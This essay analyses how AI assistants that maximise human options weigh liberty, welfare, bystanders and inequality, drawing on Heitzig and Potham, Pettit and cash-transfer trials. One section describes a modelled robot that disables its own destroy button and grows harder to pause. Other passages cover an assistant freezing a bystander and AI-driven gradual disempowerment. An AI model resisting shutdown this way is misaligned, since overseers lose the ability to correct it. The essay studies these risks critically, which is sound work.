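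Wall considers someone who carefully chooses among several options and later learns that only the one she chose was ever available. He thinks she would feel that her choice had lacked something significant. A welfarist who cares only about experience would say nothing was wrong until she found out. But people may care whether their lives are what they seem to be, as Nozick's experience machine suggests, and a broader theory of welfare can include real control over one's life. Wall treats autonomy as one of several components of well-being.

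At that point, the welfarist and Hurka might agree that Rose's alternatives improved her life and disagree only about whether to call the improvement welfare. They would still have to decide how much the improvement counts.

### Ten units to spend

To see what each view implies for an agent's objective, suppose an assistant has 10 units of money and effort to spend on the woman. It spends $L$ units on her liberty and the remaining $G=10-L$ on other goods, such as food and medical care.

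If liberty is valuable only as a means, the agent should value it by what she gains from using it. Suppose she gains $4\sqrt{L}$, so that each extra unit of liberty adds less than the one before. Her life then scores $G+4\sqrt{L}$.

If liberty and other goods are both necessary, and neither makes up for a lack of the other, we can score her life by whichever she has less of:

$$V=\min(L,G).$$

If liberty is good in itself, the simplest rule adds it to the other goods with some weight $w$:

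$$V=wL+G.$$

| Liberty | Other goods | Liberty only useful | Lesser of the two | Added, $w=0.9$ | Added, $w=1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 6 | 14 | 4 | 9.6 | 10.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 13.9 | 5 | 9.5 | 11 |
| 10 | 0 | 12.6 | 0 | 9 | 12 |

Under the first rule, the best plan is to spend 4 units on liberty, but this amount depends on how much she gains by choosing for herself. If the assistant became so good at choosing for her that this gain fell to $2\sqrt{L}$, the best amount would fall to 1 unit.

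Under the second rule, spending everything or nothing on liberty scores 0, and an even split scores 5, the highest possible score. Raz's idea of an adequate range suggests a variation. If 3 units buy adequate liberty and spending more on it adds nothing, the agent should spend 3 units on liberty and 7 on everything else.

The third rule protects liberty poorly. With a weight of 0.9, liberty counts as good in itself, but the agent still devotes no resources to it because they would produce slightly more value if used for other goods. With a weight of 1.2, the agent devotes everything to liberty and lets her go hungry. The agent has reason to trade liberty away whenever its weight is below 1, the weight of the other goods, and at exactly 1 it is indifferent between all the splits. If each further unit of a good added less value, the agent's plans would be more moderate, but it would still give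 up liberty for a large enough gain in other goods.

Pellegrino's view, on which liberty increases the value of other things, is better represented by multiplying $L$ and $G$ than by adding them. The product $L\times G$ is 25 for an even split and 0 at either extreme, so maximising it leads to the same plan as the second rule. An agent built by someone who denies that liberty has value of its own could therefore protect more liberty than an agent built by someone who thinks it does.

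### Maximising liberty or respecting it

All these rules let the agent take away some liberty to produce more of something else, or more liberty overall. Suppose the assistant locks the woman's front door every Tuesday evening until she finishes a cooking lesson. She loses a few hours of freedom each week, but the dishes she learns will give her more options for the rest of her life, so an agent that maximises her lifetime options would lock the door.

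Wall's theory gives this agent some support. He thinks we should generally accept a worse set of options for a while if it makes a person's life more autonomous as a whole. But he discusses only how autonomy contributes to welfare, and sets aside the view that we must respect people's autonomy. On that view, a doctor must accept a patient's refusal of life-saving treatment even if the treatment would clearly be best for her.

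Robert Nozick developed a theory of this second kind in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He described rights as side-constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal. He contrasted this view with a "utilitarianism of rights", which aims to minimise violations of rights and so could require violating one right to prevent several other violations. A side-constraint against locking people in would forbid the assistant to lock the door even if this were the only way to spare her a longer confinement later.

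In a formal objective, a side-constraint removes certain actions from the list before the agent compares scores. No score is then high enough to buy them back. (Nozick left open whether constraints give way when the alternative is a catastrophe.)

An objective can't consist only of constraints, since an assistant that did nothing would satisfy them all. Constraints also protect only what the chosen rights cover. Carter argues that Nozick defines freedom in terms of rights, and so can't use freedom to justify those rights. If a hungry person's freedom doesn't include taking a loaf from a shop merely because the loaf belongs to someone else, nobody can defend ownership rules by saying they are good for freedom.

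John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) protects liberty differently, by ranking the basic liberties ahead of economic gains. A society may restrict them only for the sake of liberty, never to make people richer. If we applied this ranking to the 10 units without any limits, the agent would spend them all on liberty, because the smallest gain in liberty would outrank any amount of food.

Rawls avoided this result by giving priority to a list of particular liberties, such as freedom of conscience and political speech, rather than to liberty in general. If securing these liberties for the woman takes 4 units, the agent can use the other 6 for whatever helps her most. He also gave these liberties full priority only in societies well enough off for people to exercise them.

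A designer could write a similar list for a household assistant. It might include leaving the house, seeing friends, refusing food and switching the assistant off. The agent would secure these options first and could trade others, such as a choice between kinds of pasta, against comfort or cost. This seems more sensible than maximising the total, but somebody has to decide what goes on the list, so the approach no longer avoids judging options.

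### The kindly master

An agent that leaves all of a person's options open may still have the power to remove them. Philip Pettit made this kind of power the central problem of freedom in *Republicanism* (1997). His example is a slave whose kind master never interferes with him but could do so whenever he liked. Pettit calls this domination, and he thinks that it makes the slave unfree.

Pettit later used one of Berlin's arguments to defend this view. Berlin held that a prisoner can't become free by ceasing to want to leave, so freedom requires that doors be open whether or not the person wants to go through them. Pettit added that a person shouldn't be able to become free by charming the doorkeeper either, because if she has to keep the doorkeeper's favour for the doors to stay open, she is still under the doorkeeper's control.

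AI agents could put many people in the slave's position without treating anyone badly. Suppose that the woman can cook two dishes and her assistant will make six more whenever she asks, which gives her a choice of eight dishes, or 3 bits. But she has no contract, and the company that runs the assistant can withdraw it at any time, leaving her with two dishes, or 1 bit. If there is a 5 per cent chance that she will be without it next year, her expected choice is $0.95\times3+0.05\times1=2.9$ bits. Her dependence lowers her expected choice by only a tenth of a bit, so an agent that maximised this number would have little reason to teach her to cook.

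If we counted only the dishes she could still make without the assistant, she would have 1 bit. Four cooking lessons, each teaching her one new dish, would raise this to 2.58 bits. An agent scored this way would try to make her less dependent on it.

Heitzig and Potham's robot partly solves this problem, because it gains by promising a cautious person that it won't lock the kitchen at night. But a trusting person already plans to cook late, so a promise adds nothing to her measured power, even though on Pettit's view she is as dominated as the cautious person. A promise also protects either of them only if someone can make the robot keep it.

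Carter rejects Pettit's account of freedom. If domination reduces freedom by making interference more likely, an ordinary measure of freedom already includes it. If the mere possibility of interference is enough to make someone completely unfree, then virtually everyone is. And if Pettit's point is about what the law should forbid others to do to us, Carter thinks Pettit has changed the subject from freedom to legal status.

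In *Domination and Freedom*, Boccacci (2023) takes a position between them. He argues that domination lowers the quality of a slave's freedom, even under a benevolent master who rarely interferes. The slave may have as many options as a free person, but they are worth less to him in several ways.

Carter's objection matters less to a designer than to a theorist. A designer can ask what the woman could still do if one particular agent, or the company behind it, stopped cooperating, without considering what every possible combination of people could do to her. Even this test needs limits, since she also depends on the water company and that doesn't mean she should dig her own well. For Pettit, the water company is different because, if properly regulated, it can't cut her off at will. An assistant could therefore reduce domination without teaching her anything, if the law gave her a right to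 its help.

### Boundaries and extremes

In ordinary life, respecting people's freedom and improving their welfare usually go together. The abolition of slavery, for example, can be defended because it gave people liberty or because it ended a great deal of suffering, and either argument is enough. This is weaker evidence that the two aims would still go together if a very powerful agent pursued them.

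Suppose an assistant scores every plan for the woman on welfare and on options, and the two scores are closely but not perfectly correlated. If it compares ten plans, the same one may well be best on both. But if the scores follow a normal distribution, the chance that one plan is best on both falls towards zero as the number of plans grows. An assistant that can only suggest recipes will choose something good in both ways. A system able to rearrange her whole life might find that the plan with the highest welfare leaves her nothing to decide, while the plan with the most options has her acquiring abilities for the rest of her life.

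In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the same danger on a larger scale. Clippy is an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, and Carlsmith worries that the reasoning behind fearing Clippy applies to people as well. We might not trust another human to optimise the universe according to his own values, however carefully he had thought about them. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of pleasure could each regard the other's perfect world as a waste.

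Carlsmith looks for an alternative in liberalism, under which people can pursue different goals but should respect one another's boundaries, cooperate on terms that benefit both sides and leave each other some space. An option-maximising agent doesn't automatically meet this standard. With enough power, it could override everybody's plans to fill the world with options, as Clippy would with paperclips.

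Respecting boundaries also causes problems in extreme cases. Most people would stop someone from jumping off a building, and few would let a person torture others just because he did it on his own land. People may also use their freedom to gain enough power to invade everyone else's territory.

Carlsmith admits even ordinary cases are hard, because we first have to decide when something becomes someone's property. He wonders whether wild animals have rights to their territory, and whether one could tax rich paperclip lovers to help a much larger number of poor staple lovers.

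## Whose options count when they conflict

Respect for boundaries doesn't settle how people should share things that don't belong to any one of them, such as a road or a free hour in a meeting room. When one person gains options in these cases, another often loses some. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for her team to coordinate their own work. This can happen simply because the score the assistant maximises leaves out the team.

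### Bystanders

In that paper, Claire Yang and colleagues study bystanders, people whom an assistant affects although it works for someone else. They measure a bystander's loss by comparing two assistants in the same surroundings. Let $J_B(\pi)$ be the bystander's effective empowerment when the assistant follows policy $\pi$. The disempowerment that a trained assistant $\pi_A$ causes is

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A),$$

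where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference assistant. If a neighbour has 12 bits in total with the reference assistant and 9 with the trained one, the trained one has cost him 3 bits. Unlike a count of reachable states, this measure also registers a loss if he can still end up in all the same places but no longer has any influence over which.

Yang and colleagues prove a theorem about when a bystander loses out. They define trade-off actions as those that raise the user's long-run empowerment above what the reference assistant would give her and lower the bystander's by at least $\delta$ bits. Suppose the trained assistant takes $\eta$ more of these actions than the reference assistant, and everything else it does differently gives the bystander at most $\epsilon$ bits. Then he loses overall whenever $\eta\delta>\epsilon$. For example, if the assistant blocks the kitchen 20 extra times and a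 neighbour loses 0.1 bits each time, he loses 2 bits, which outweighs 1.5 bits of accidental benefits. The theorem does little more than add up gains and losses, and it doesn't establish how often assistants take such actions.

To find out, they generated 400 random layouts of a five-by-five grid, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. A simulated user and a simulated bystander headed for goal squares, scored a point on arrival and then received new goals. Walls and movable boxes stood in the way, and some boxes hemmed the user in at the start. One version of the assistant maximised the user's empowerment, and the other inferred her goal and tried to help her reach it. Neither version's score included the bystander. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

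| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The differences between the two objectives in the top two rows could easily be due to chance, but those in the bottom two could not. Giving the assistant more abilities did not always make things worse for bystanders. The empowerment-maximising assistant disempowered fewer bystanders when it could move any box, perhaps because it had more ways to help the user without getting in anyone's way.

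The ability to freeze the bystander had opposite effects under the two objectives. Yang and colleagues suggest that for an assistant pursuing an inferred goal, the bystander's movements are noise that interferes with the user's progress, and freezing him removes it. In the runs they inspected, this assistant repeatedly froze him when he tried to move near the user. The empowerment-maximising assistant got its score from three-step simulations in which the bystander moved at random. Because the simulations already accounted for his movements, the assistant had less reason to stop them.

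If this explanation is right, the 27 per cent rate depends partly on how the experimenters estimated empowerment. An assistant that forecast more accurately could predict that the bystander was about to block the only doorway, and might well increase the user's control by freezing him.

The rates also depend on which assistant is used as the reference. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant left the box there because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. This counts as disempowerment only because the reference assistant, which moved boxes at random, would sometimes have freed him. He was no worse off than he would have been with no assistant. The choice of reference therefore determines whether failing to help someone counts as harming him, which is a moral question that the experiment can't settle.

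In other cases, the assistant simply got in the bystander's way. One assistant, which could push boxes but not pull them, pushed some towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode while the bystander kept trying to reach it.

### Adding up two people's bits

One remedy is to maximise the sum of the user's empowerment and the bystander's. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 further layouts, in which people had to collect a key before they could enter their goal squares. An assistant that worked only for the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised his empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also scored more points, but the user scored fewer.

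Someone who had paid for the assistant might object to that result, and there is no special reason to use equal weights. Yang and colleagues say there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise. They add that with many bystanders, an assistant might need to know an unrealistic amount about what each of them can do.

Adding up bits also does little to protect a person who has few options. Each doubling of a person's options adds one bit, so halving one person's options and doubling another's leaves the sum unchanged. An assistant could cut the neighbour's options from two to one and offset this by raising the user's from 1,000 to 2,000.

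### Combining the power of many people

Heitzig and Potham designed their robot to serve a whole population, so they needed a formula that combines everyone's individual power $I_h$ into an aggregate $P$. They derive it from these conditions:

- Only people's individual powers matter, and it makes no difference who has which.
- $P$ rises continuously with each person's power.
- A person who is equally powerful in two situations makes no difference to which ranks higher.
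- Adding a person with unlimited power leaves $P$ unchanged.
- Discounting everyone's capabilities by the same factor never changes a ranking.
- Moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raises $P$, as long as their order doesn't reverse.
- For a single person, $P$ adds up across independent parts of her life, as individual power does.

One can replace the condition about moving power with a requirement that some losses to one person are too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to offset. The first condition already makes this robot different from most products, because a household assistant built this way would give its owner and its owner's neighbour equal weight.

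As with individual power, Debreu's theorem implies that $P$ must be a transformed sum of some function of each person's power. Discounting all capabilities by the same factor subtracts the same number of bits from each person's power. Only three kinds of increasing function keep every ranking unchanged after such a subtraction: a straight line, a rising exponential such as $2^{\xi I}$, and a curve that levels off, such as $-2^{-\xi I}$.

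Heitzig and Potham use the condition about moving power to pick the curve that levels off. But the condition about unlimited power already excludes the other two curves, because under either one, the newcomer's contribution would outweigh everyone else's. So a designer who accepts that condition is committed to a strong aversion to inequality, even though the condition doesn't mention inequality. A utilitarian would reject the same condition applied to welfare, because she thinks an immensely happy newcomer makes the world much better.

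The condition about a single person then fixes the final transformation as a logarithm:

$$P = -\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}.$$

Each person adds a term $2^{-\xi I_h}$ to the sum, and the robot tries to keep the sum small. The positive parameter $\xi$ (xi) sets how much the least powerful people count. With $\xi=2$, a person with one option adds 1, a person with two adds 1/4, a person with four adds 1/16 and a person with a thousand adds one millionth. Once someone has many options, giving her more hardly changes the sum.

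### The last bit of choice

Suppose $\xi$ is 2 and the robot reduces a man's options from two to one. His term rises from 1/4 to 1, an increase of 3/4. Three other people with two options each have terms that add up to 3/4. Those terms would fall to zero only if the three had unlimited power, so no gain to them can make up for his loss.

Four people with two options each have terms that add up to 1, so a large enough gain to them can outweigh his loss. If each of the four goes to four options, the sum over all five people is $1+4\times\tfrac{1}{16}=1.25$, the same as the original $5\times\tfrac14$. If each goes to five, their gain would outweigh his loss.

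Heitzig and Potham prove that no gains to $k$ others who have one bit each can make up for one person's loss of his last bit if $k\le2^{\xi}-1$. Their earlier paper sets $\xi$ to 1, which protects him against gains to any one other person. Trades between people with many options are much easier to justify. With $\xi=1$, the robot may take one option from someone who has a hundred if it gives two to someone else who has a hundred, or five to someone who has two hundred.

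Heitzig and Potham concede that this much aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but they defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights, an idea from a 1996 paper by Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura. But a right in Nozick's sense wouldn't lapse because a fourth person stood to gain. $\xi$ would have to be about 20 to protect one man's last remaining choice against gains to a million others. The robot would then focus almost entirely on whoever had the least power, even if it could barely raise that person's power.

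The protection is also weaker when the others have less than one bit each. The robot would have a reason to take the man's last choice and give it to a woman who has a single option if she would gain slightly more than one bit from it.

### Bits compared with welfare

Suppose the woman who cooks badly shares a kitchen with a neighbour, and her assistant can divide the kitchen in three ways. To compare the methods, let her welfare be 6, 8 and 9 under the three arrangements. If the neighbour only wants to heat soup, which every arrangement allows, his welfare is 5 in all three. If he wants to cook, it is 5, 2 and 0.

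| Arrangement | Her options | His options | Sum of bits | $P$ with $\xi=2$ | Total welfare if he wants soup | Total welfare if he wants to cook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared equally | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.0 | 11 | 11 |
| Mostly hers | 32 | 2 | 6 | 2.0 | 13 | 10 |
| Hers alone | 128 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 14 | 9 |

An assistant that added up bits would shut the neighbour out, and one that maximised $P$ would share the kitchen equally. Neither decision depends on what he wants. An assistant that added up welfare would share the kitchen if he wanted to cook and let her have it if he only wanted soup, which seems sensible. But it would have to find out what he wanted and compare the benefit to him with the benefit to her.

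Heitzig and Potham claim that using capabilities instead of utility prevents a "utility monster", someone with enormously strong desires, from getting most of the resources. Capabilities always lie between 0 and 1, whereas utility has no natural scale.

However, individual power depends on how many goals the designer lists for each person. If the designer splits each of the neighbour's goals into ten versions, each as attainable as the original, his measured power rises by $\log_2 10\approx3.3$ bits although nothing in his life has changed. When $\xi$ is 2, this divides his term in $P$ by 100, so the robot would treat him as a powerful man and give much less weight to what he lost. Decisions based on a sum of bits wouldn't change, because the split adds the same amount to every arrangement. The measure of combined power doesn't require comparing the strength of people's desires, but it does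 require equally detailed lists of goals for everyone.

### Later years and uncertain outcomes

The aggregate $P$ describes one moment. To plan ahead, the robot has to combine its values over time and across outcomes that it can't predict. Heitzig and Potham use the formula

$$L=-\log_2\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{u\ge t}\gamma_r^{\,u-t}\,2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}\Big],$$

where $t$ is the present, $u$ runs over present and future steps, and $\gamma_r$ is the robot's discount factor. A larger $\eta$ makes it prefer a steady level of power to peaks and troughs, and a larger $\rho$ makes it avoid uncertainty. (In this formula $\eta$ is a parameter, with no connection to the count of trade-off actions.)

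The robot can be very cautious. Suppose there is a single step, with $\eta$ and $\rho$ both equal to 1. A guaranteed $P$ of 2 gives a term of 1/4. A coin toss between a $P$ of 1 and a higher $P$ gives at least half of 1/2, which is also 1/4, so the toss is never preferable, however high the other $P$ is. The axioms for uncertainty would also allow a robot that was neutral about risk or sought it out, but Heitzig and Potham chose the cautious version because they wanted the robot to reduce uncertainty.

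It also matters whether the robot combines people first or times first. Suppose a good kitchen gives its user 3 bits of power a day and a bad one gives 1. Two neighbours could swap kitchens daily, or one could keep the good kitchen for ever. If the robot combines people first, one person has 3 bits and the other has 1 every day under both plans, so $P$ is the same and the robot is indifferent. If it first worked out each person's power over a lifetime, it would prefer swapping when $\xi$ is 2 and $\eta$ is 1.

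Most people would say that swapping is fairer. Heitzig and Potham describe the lifetime version as an alternative, but they combine people first, mostly for pragmatic reasons. One reason is that combining people first gives the robot a single figure for human power at each moment, which it can use as its reward. They also note that applied welfare economists usually combine people first when they compare generations, while philosophers of welfare more often start with whole lives.

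### Pausing or destroying the robot

People may come to depend on a robot that expands everyone's options. Heitzig and Potham consider one person and a robot that can enable or disable two buttons. The pause button stops the robot until the person presses it again, and the destroy button stops it permanently. Each working button adds one bit to her power because she can choose whether to press it, but she loses the robot's help while it is paused or once it is destroyed.

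They conclude that the robot would usually let her pause it, but would disable the destroy button unless it thought she was very unlikely to press it, because destruction would deprive her of its help permanently rather than for a while. In their numerical example, she has 100 bits with the robot's help and 90 without it, and the discount factor is 0.99. The robot keeps the pause button working only if it expects her to choose pausing less than about one time in eleven.

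That threshold seems far too generous. The proof raises her number of bits to a negative power, whereas the objective contains the exponential term $2^{-\xi\eta I}$. When $\xi\eta=1$, compared with having no button and a running robot, having the button halves her term while the robot runs but multiplies it by $2^9=512$ while the robot is paused. So the button is worth having only if she pauses the robot less than about one time in a thousand. If the robot's help were worth 2 bits instead of 10, the threshold would be one time in three.

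The conclusion still roughly holds, but the robot becomes harder to pause as people come to depend on it. Sometimes this would be right, for instance if the robot was keeping a patient alive. But the robot would rely on its own estimate of how useful it is. If that estimate were much too high, the button might no longer work when people had good reason to switch the robot off.

Heitzig and Potham suggest that designers could reduce this dependence by making the robot plan as if, at every step, it had a small chance of breaking down or of turning into an agent that minimises human power. It would then gain more from teaching people to manage without it. This would also ease Pettit's worry about domination, although the robot could still decide whether the buttons worked.

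The robot may also gain power by accident. If it does research to help people and shares all its findings, some of them may make sense only to the robot, so its abilities grow faster than people's. The objective doesn't discourage this, because it measures only what people can do. Heitzig and Potham call it debatable whether this is a problem if human power is growing too. It is at least a risk, since the robot would keep its advantage if its objective later turned out to be faulty.

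### Losing influence a little at a time

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of society without any machine seizing it. Voters and consumers influence states and companies partly because those institutions need human workers, taxpayers and officials. As AI systems take over more labour and thinking, institutions need people less and have less reason to serve them. This could weaken human influence over the economy, culture and government at the same time, until people could no longer reverse the loss.

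In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this account includes only feedback that makes matters worse, while people also interpret what is happening to them and organise against it. Societies have often changed how they used a technology, so he thinks a slide into powerlessness without serious conflict is unlikely. This is a fair objection to treating the slide as the default. But resistance depends on leverage, and a strike achieves little once the employer can run the factory without the strikers. His objection is therefore strongest for the early stages, when institutions still need people.

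The danger applies to option-maximising assistants because each could serve its own user well while all of them together weakened everyone's influence. The scheduling assistant that takes the best rooms is a small example. An objective that covers the whole population should do better, but measuring individual power is a poor way to detect this kind of loss. One voter can almost never change who governs. If elections stopped mattering, her chance of changing the government would fall from almost zero to zero, and her measured power would barely change until the new rulers began to restrict her.

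Heitzig and Potham mention a possible remedy in a footnote: the robot could also measure the power of groups by which shared goals their members could attain together. An electorate would then lose a great deal of power if its votes no longer counted. But any set of people can form a group, and a town of 30 people contains more than a billion possible groups, so the designer would have to decide which ones matter.

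### Where the weights come from

No experiment can show what $\xi$ ought to be. Observing people may reveal how many goals each of them can attain, but not how much power one person should lose for a given gain to another. Welfare economists face the same question, and Heitzig and Potham took several axioms from welfare economics, including the one about moving power to the less powerful. A designer could replace power with welfare in the formula for $P$ and get the same aversion to inequality. A utilitarian would instead add up welfare without extra weight for the worst off, and someone who cared only about the worst off would make $\xi$ extremely large.

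The designer also has to decide who is included. Heitzig and Potham expect difficulties with who counts as human and with population ethics, which concerns how many people there should be. Their formula has an extreme implication for population ethics. Each new person lowers $P$, however powerful she is, because everyone whose power is finite adds something to the sum. With $\xi=2$, one person with 2 bits has a $P$ of 4, but two such people have a $P$ of 3.

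For the couple deciding whether to have a child, a robot that included the child in its calculation would count both the lost holidays and the child's existence against having one. Averaging people's terms instead of adding them would remove the penalty for the child's existence, since a newcomer as powerful as everyone else would leave the result unchanged. But a newcomer with unlimited power would then raise $P$, which breaks the condition that made the formula favour the powerless.

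## What is owed to people with little or no power

Heitzig and Potham begin from the idea that people have a duty to empower others, especially those with little power. They say one can defend this duty by its consequences, as an obligation or as part of good character. But people lack power for different reasons. A destitute man could do a great deal if he had food, money or schooling. A newborn baby, a woman with advanced dementia and a man in his last hours can do almost nothing, whatever anyone gives them. More options and a better life usually go together for the destitute, but the lives of people who can barely act can improve without their options increasing at all.

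### The price of a bit

Doubling anyone's options adds one bit, so an agent that adds up everyone's bits gains as much by raising a woman's options from 1,000 to 2,000 as by raising a destitute man's from one to two. It will therefore spend its budget on whoever's options are cheapest to double.

An agent that maximises people's options will sometimes favour the poor. If options rise in proportion to income, an extra dollar a day doubles the options of someone who lives on one dollar, a gain of one bit, but adds only 1 per cent to those of someone who lives on a hundred. But many options depend on what a person already has. A new app costing ten cents might double the options of someone with a phone, a bank account and a delivery address. A man in a village without electricity might need a 300-dollar solar panel to double his. With the same 300 dollars, the agent could buy 3,000 bits for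 people with phones.

Heitzig and Potham's formula for combining people's power reverses this, because it protects a person's last bit of choice. The robot tries to minimise a sum. With $\xi=2$, the man's gain lowers that sum by 0.75, while the woman's lowers it by 0.00000075. The robot would buy him the panel unless the same money could double the options of more than a million people like her.

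### Money and freedom

Some people deny that freedom gives the man any claim to a solar panel. Cohen, in *Freedom and Money*, sets out their argument in five steps:

1. Interference by other people reduces freedom, but a lack of means does not.
2. Someone without money lacks means but does not suffer interference.
3. So poverty is not a lack of freedom.
4. The primary task of government is to protect freedom.
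5. So relieving poverty is not part of that task.

Berlin and Rawls accepted the first three steps but rejected the conclusion, because they thought a government should also care about whether people can use their freedom. Cohen rejects the second step. His example is an able-bodied woman who is too poor to visit her sister in Glasgow. She is able to walk to the train and board it, but the conductor will put her off. An airline stops a passenger without a ticket just as the state stops one without a passport. Since the point of money is to remove this kind of interference, Cohen concludes that money gives people freedom itself, not just the ability to use it.

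A libertarian can agree about the train and still deny that anyone owes the woman a ticket. On this view, liberty gives no one a claim to resources, and the state violates other people's rights if it takes her fare from them by force. Robert Nozick thought that taxing people's earnings was on a par with forced labour.

The reply leaves the libertarian needing a separate argument that the present owners are entitled to what they have. If moving money from one person to another also moves freedom, then freedom alone favours neither the present distribution nor a new one. Cohen doesn't claim that societies that use money are less free than others, because every form of society grants some freedoms and withholds others.

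The libertarian objection limits what AI agents may take, but not whom they may help. Libertarians would have no grounds to complain if a charity used voluntary donations to build an assistant for destitute people. They could object to a robot that moved wealth around a whole population to even out people's power.

Cohen's argument also applies only when someone would stop a person from acting. In the sense of freedom he uses here, a paralysed man is free to cross a square if nobody would stop him were he able to walk. (He discusses elsewhere whether inability itself reduces freedom.) So the argument explains what is wrong with poverty, but it doesn't cover people who can't act even when nobody interferes.

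### Duties to the destitute

Henry Shue answered the libertarian more directly in *Basic Rights* (1980). He called a right basic if people can't enjoy any other right without it. Physical security is basic, because threats can keep a person from voting or speaking. Subsistence is also basic, because a starving person can't make much use of freedom of assembly. Shue defined subsistence as clean air and water, adequate food, clothing and shelter, and minimal preventive health care.

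Libertarians object that a right to food requires other people to provide something, whereas a right against assault only requires them not to attack anyone. Shue replied that every basic right involves three duties: not to deprive people of what it covers, to protect them from others who would, and to help those who have already lost it. Protecting people from assault takes police, courts and taxes, so that right also requires other people to provide something.

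Shue's argument fits an option-maximising objective fairly well, because it treats food as something that makes other things possible. Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) relies on welfare instead. Singer wrote that someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. More generally, he argued that people ought to prevent something bad when they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. He counted suffering and death from hunger as bad, and he thought distance made no moral difference. The duty to save the child would be the same even if the child could never make choices. Critics say Singer's principle demands too much, because it could require comfortable people to keep giving until they are nearly as poor as those they help.

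Onora O'Neill, in *Faces of Hunger* (1986), started from what people who act owe to one another. Hungry people are easy to coerce because they can't safely refuse an offer. This is a problem for an objective that counts options. If a man's only alternative is to go hungry, a 16-hour shift in a dangerous quarry and a modest pension would each add one option, and so one bit. But only the pension would protect him from coercion, because it would let him turn down work like the quarry shift.

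O'Neill also doubted that declaring a right to food achieves much until someone has settled who must provide the food. Robert Goodin proposed an answer in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985). He held that people are responsible for those whose interests depend on their actions and choices. This explains why parents owe more to their own children than to a stranger's, and it also gives strangers a duty when nobody else can help. On Goodin's view, a company whose assistant manages a patient's medicines would owe the patient more than a passer-by would.

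### Turning resources into abilities

If the destitute are owed resources, an equal share may not be the right amount. In his 1979 lecture *Equality of What?*, Amartya Sen pointed out that people turn resources into abilities at different rates. A bicycle takes one person to work but is no use to another who can't move her legs. Sen therefore proposed comparing people by their capabilities. He criticised utilitarianism on the same ground. If a disabled woman gets less pleasure from each pound than other people do, a utilitarian who maximises total pleasure will give her less money, although she needs more.

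In their example of dividing resources between two people, Heitzig and Potham find that their robot would usually give equal shares, but they assume that the same share gives each person the same power.

Suppose a robot has 8 units to divide between two neighbours. One gains one bit of power from each unit. The other uses a wheelchair and has to pay a helper for every trip, so she gains only half a bit. Equal shares would give him 4 bits and her 2. A robot that maximised the total number of bits would give her nothing, because each unit gives her neighbour twice as much power. With $\xi=2$, Heitzig and Potham's formula would give her 5 units and him 3, so she would have 2.5 bits and he would have 3. Their power still isn't quite equal, but the division goes in the direction Sen wanted, provided the robot's model of the world includes the cost of her trips.

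### What happened when people received cash

Unconditional cash is close to a pure gift of options, because the recipient decides how to spend it. Trials of such payments therefore provide some evidence about whether giving poor people more options improves their lives.

Between 2011 and 2013, the charity GiveDirectly sent money by mobile phone to poor households in western Kenya. The economists Johannes Haushofer and Jeremy Shapiro compared 503 households chosen by lottery to receive the money with 505 households in the same villages that were not chosen. Each chosen household got at least 404 dollars (adjusted for local prices), about twice what an average household consumed in a month, and some got 1,525 dollars.

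Nine months after the payments began, recipients consumed goods worth $193 a month, compared with $158 for non-recipients. They rated themselves 0.16 standard deviations happier and 0.26 less stressed. Haushofer and Shapiro didn't detect an increase in spending on alcohol and tobacco. But they found no large effects on health or education, and recipients' average level of the stress hormone cortisol didn't fall. Some of the reported happiness may therefore reflect a wish to please the researchers.

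Researchers disagree about whether the gains lasted. After three years, recipients still consumed about 47 dollars more a month than their neighbours, according to the Center for Global Development's *Cash Transfers Cure Poverty. Side-Effects Vary. Symptoms May Return When Treatment Stops* (2018). Yet Haushofer and Shapiro found that recipients and neighbours, taken together, were no better off than poor households in villages that had received nothing. Either the money had harmed the neighbours or the other villages were a bad comparison. The Center for Global Development thinks the comparison was bad, partly because the researchers selected households in those villages differently. If the harm were real and extended to everyone in the village, it would total about 2,530 dollars a month, compared with 153 in benefits, and nobody has explained how such a programme could do so much damage.

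Cash has probably hurt bystanders elsewhere. In the Philippines, a government programme raised the price of protein-rich foods by 6 to 8 per cent. In the same villages, stunting rose by 12 percentage points among children whose families received nothing. GiveDirectly reports a more encouraging result from another of its Kenyan programmes, where recipients and their neighbours were still spending more up to seven years later. But the charity is reporting on its own work, and the results are not yet published.

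*The Comparative Impact of Cash Transfers and a Psychotherapy Program* (Haushofer, Mudida and Shapiro, 2021) compares giving people cash, which expands their options, with trying to improve their welfare directly through therapy. A year later, people who received cash had higher psychological well-being, as well as more assets and income. The psychotherapy had no measurable effect, even on people whose mental health had been poor at the start, and adding it to the cash made little difference. The failure of one programme doesn't show that therapy can't help poor people, but it is a reason not to assume that the best way to make someone happier is to work on her happiness directly.

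Other trials in poorer countries had similar results. In *Paying for Happiness*, Kilburn, Handa and colleagues (2018) studied 3,365 extremely poor households in Malawi that had few members able to work. After a year of payments, the people who looked after these households were more satisfied with their lives and more hopeful about the future. In *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*, Knight (2026) reproduces the summary of a review that combined 115 studies of 72 programmes. The review found clear average improvements in ten of 13 outcomes, including food security, psychological well-being and children's height.

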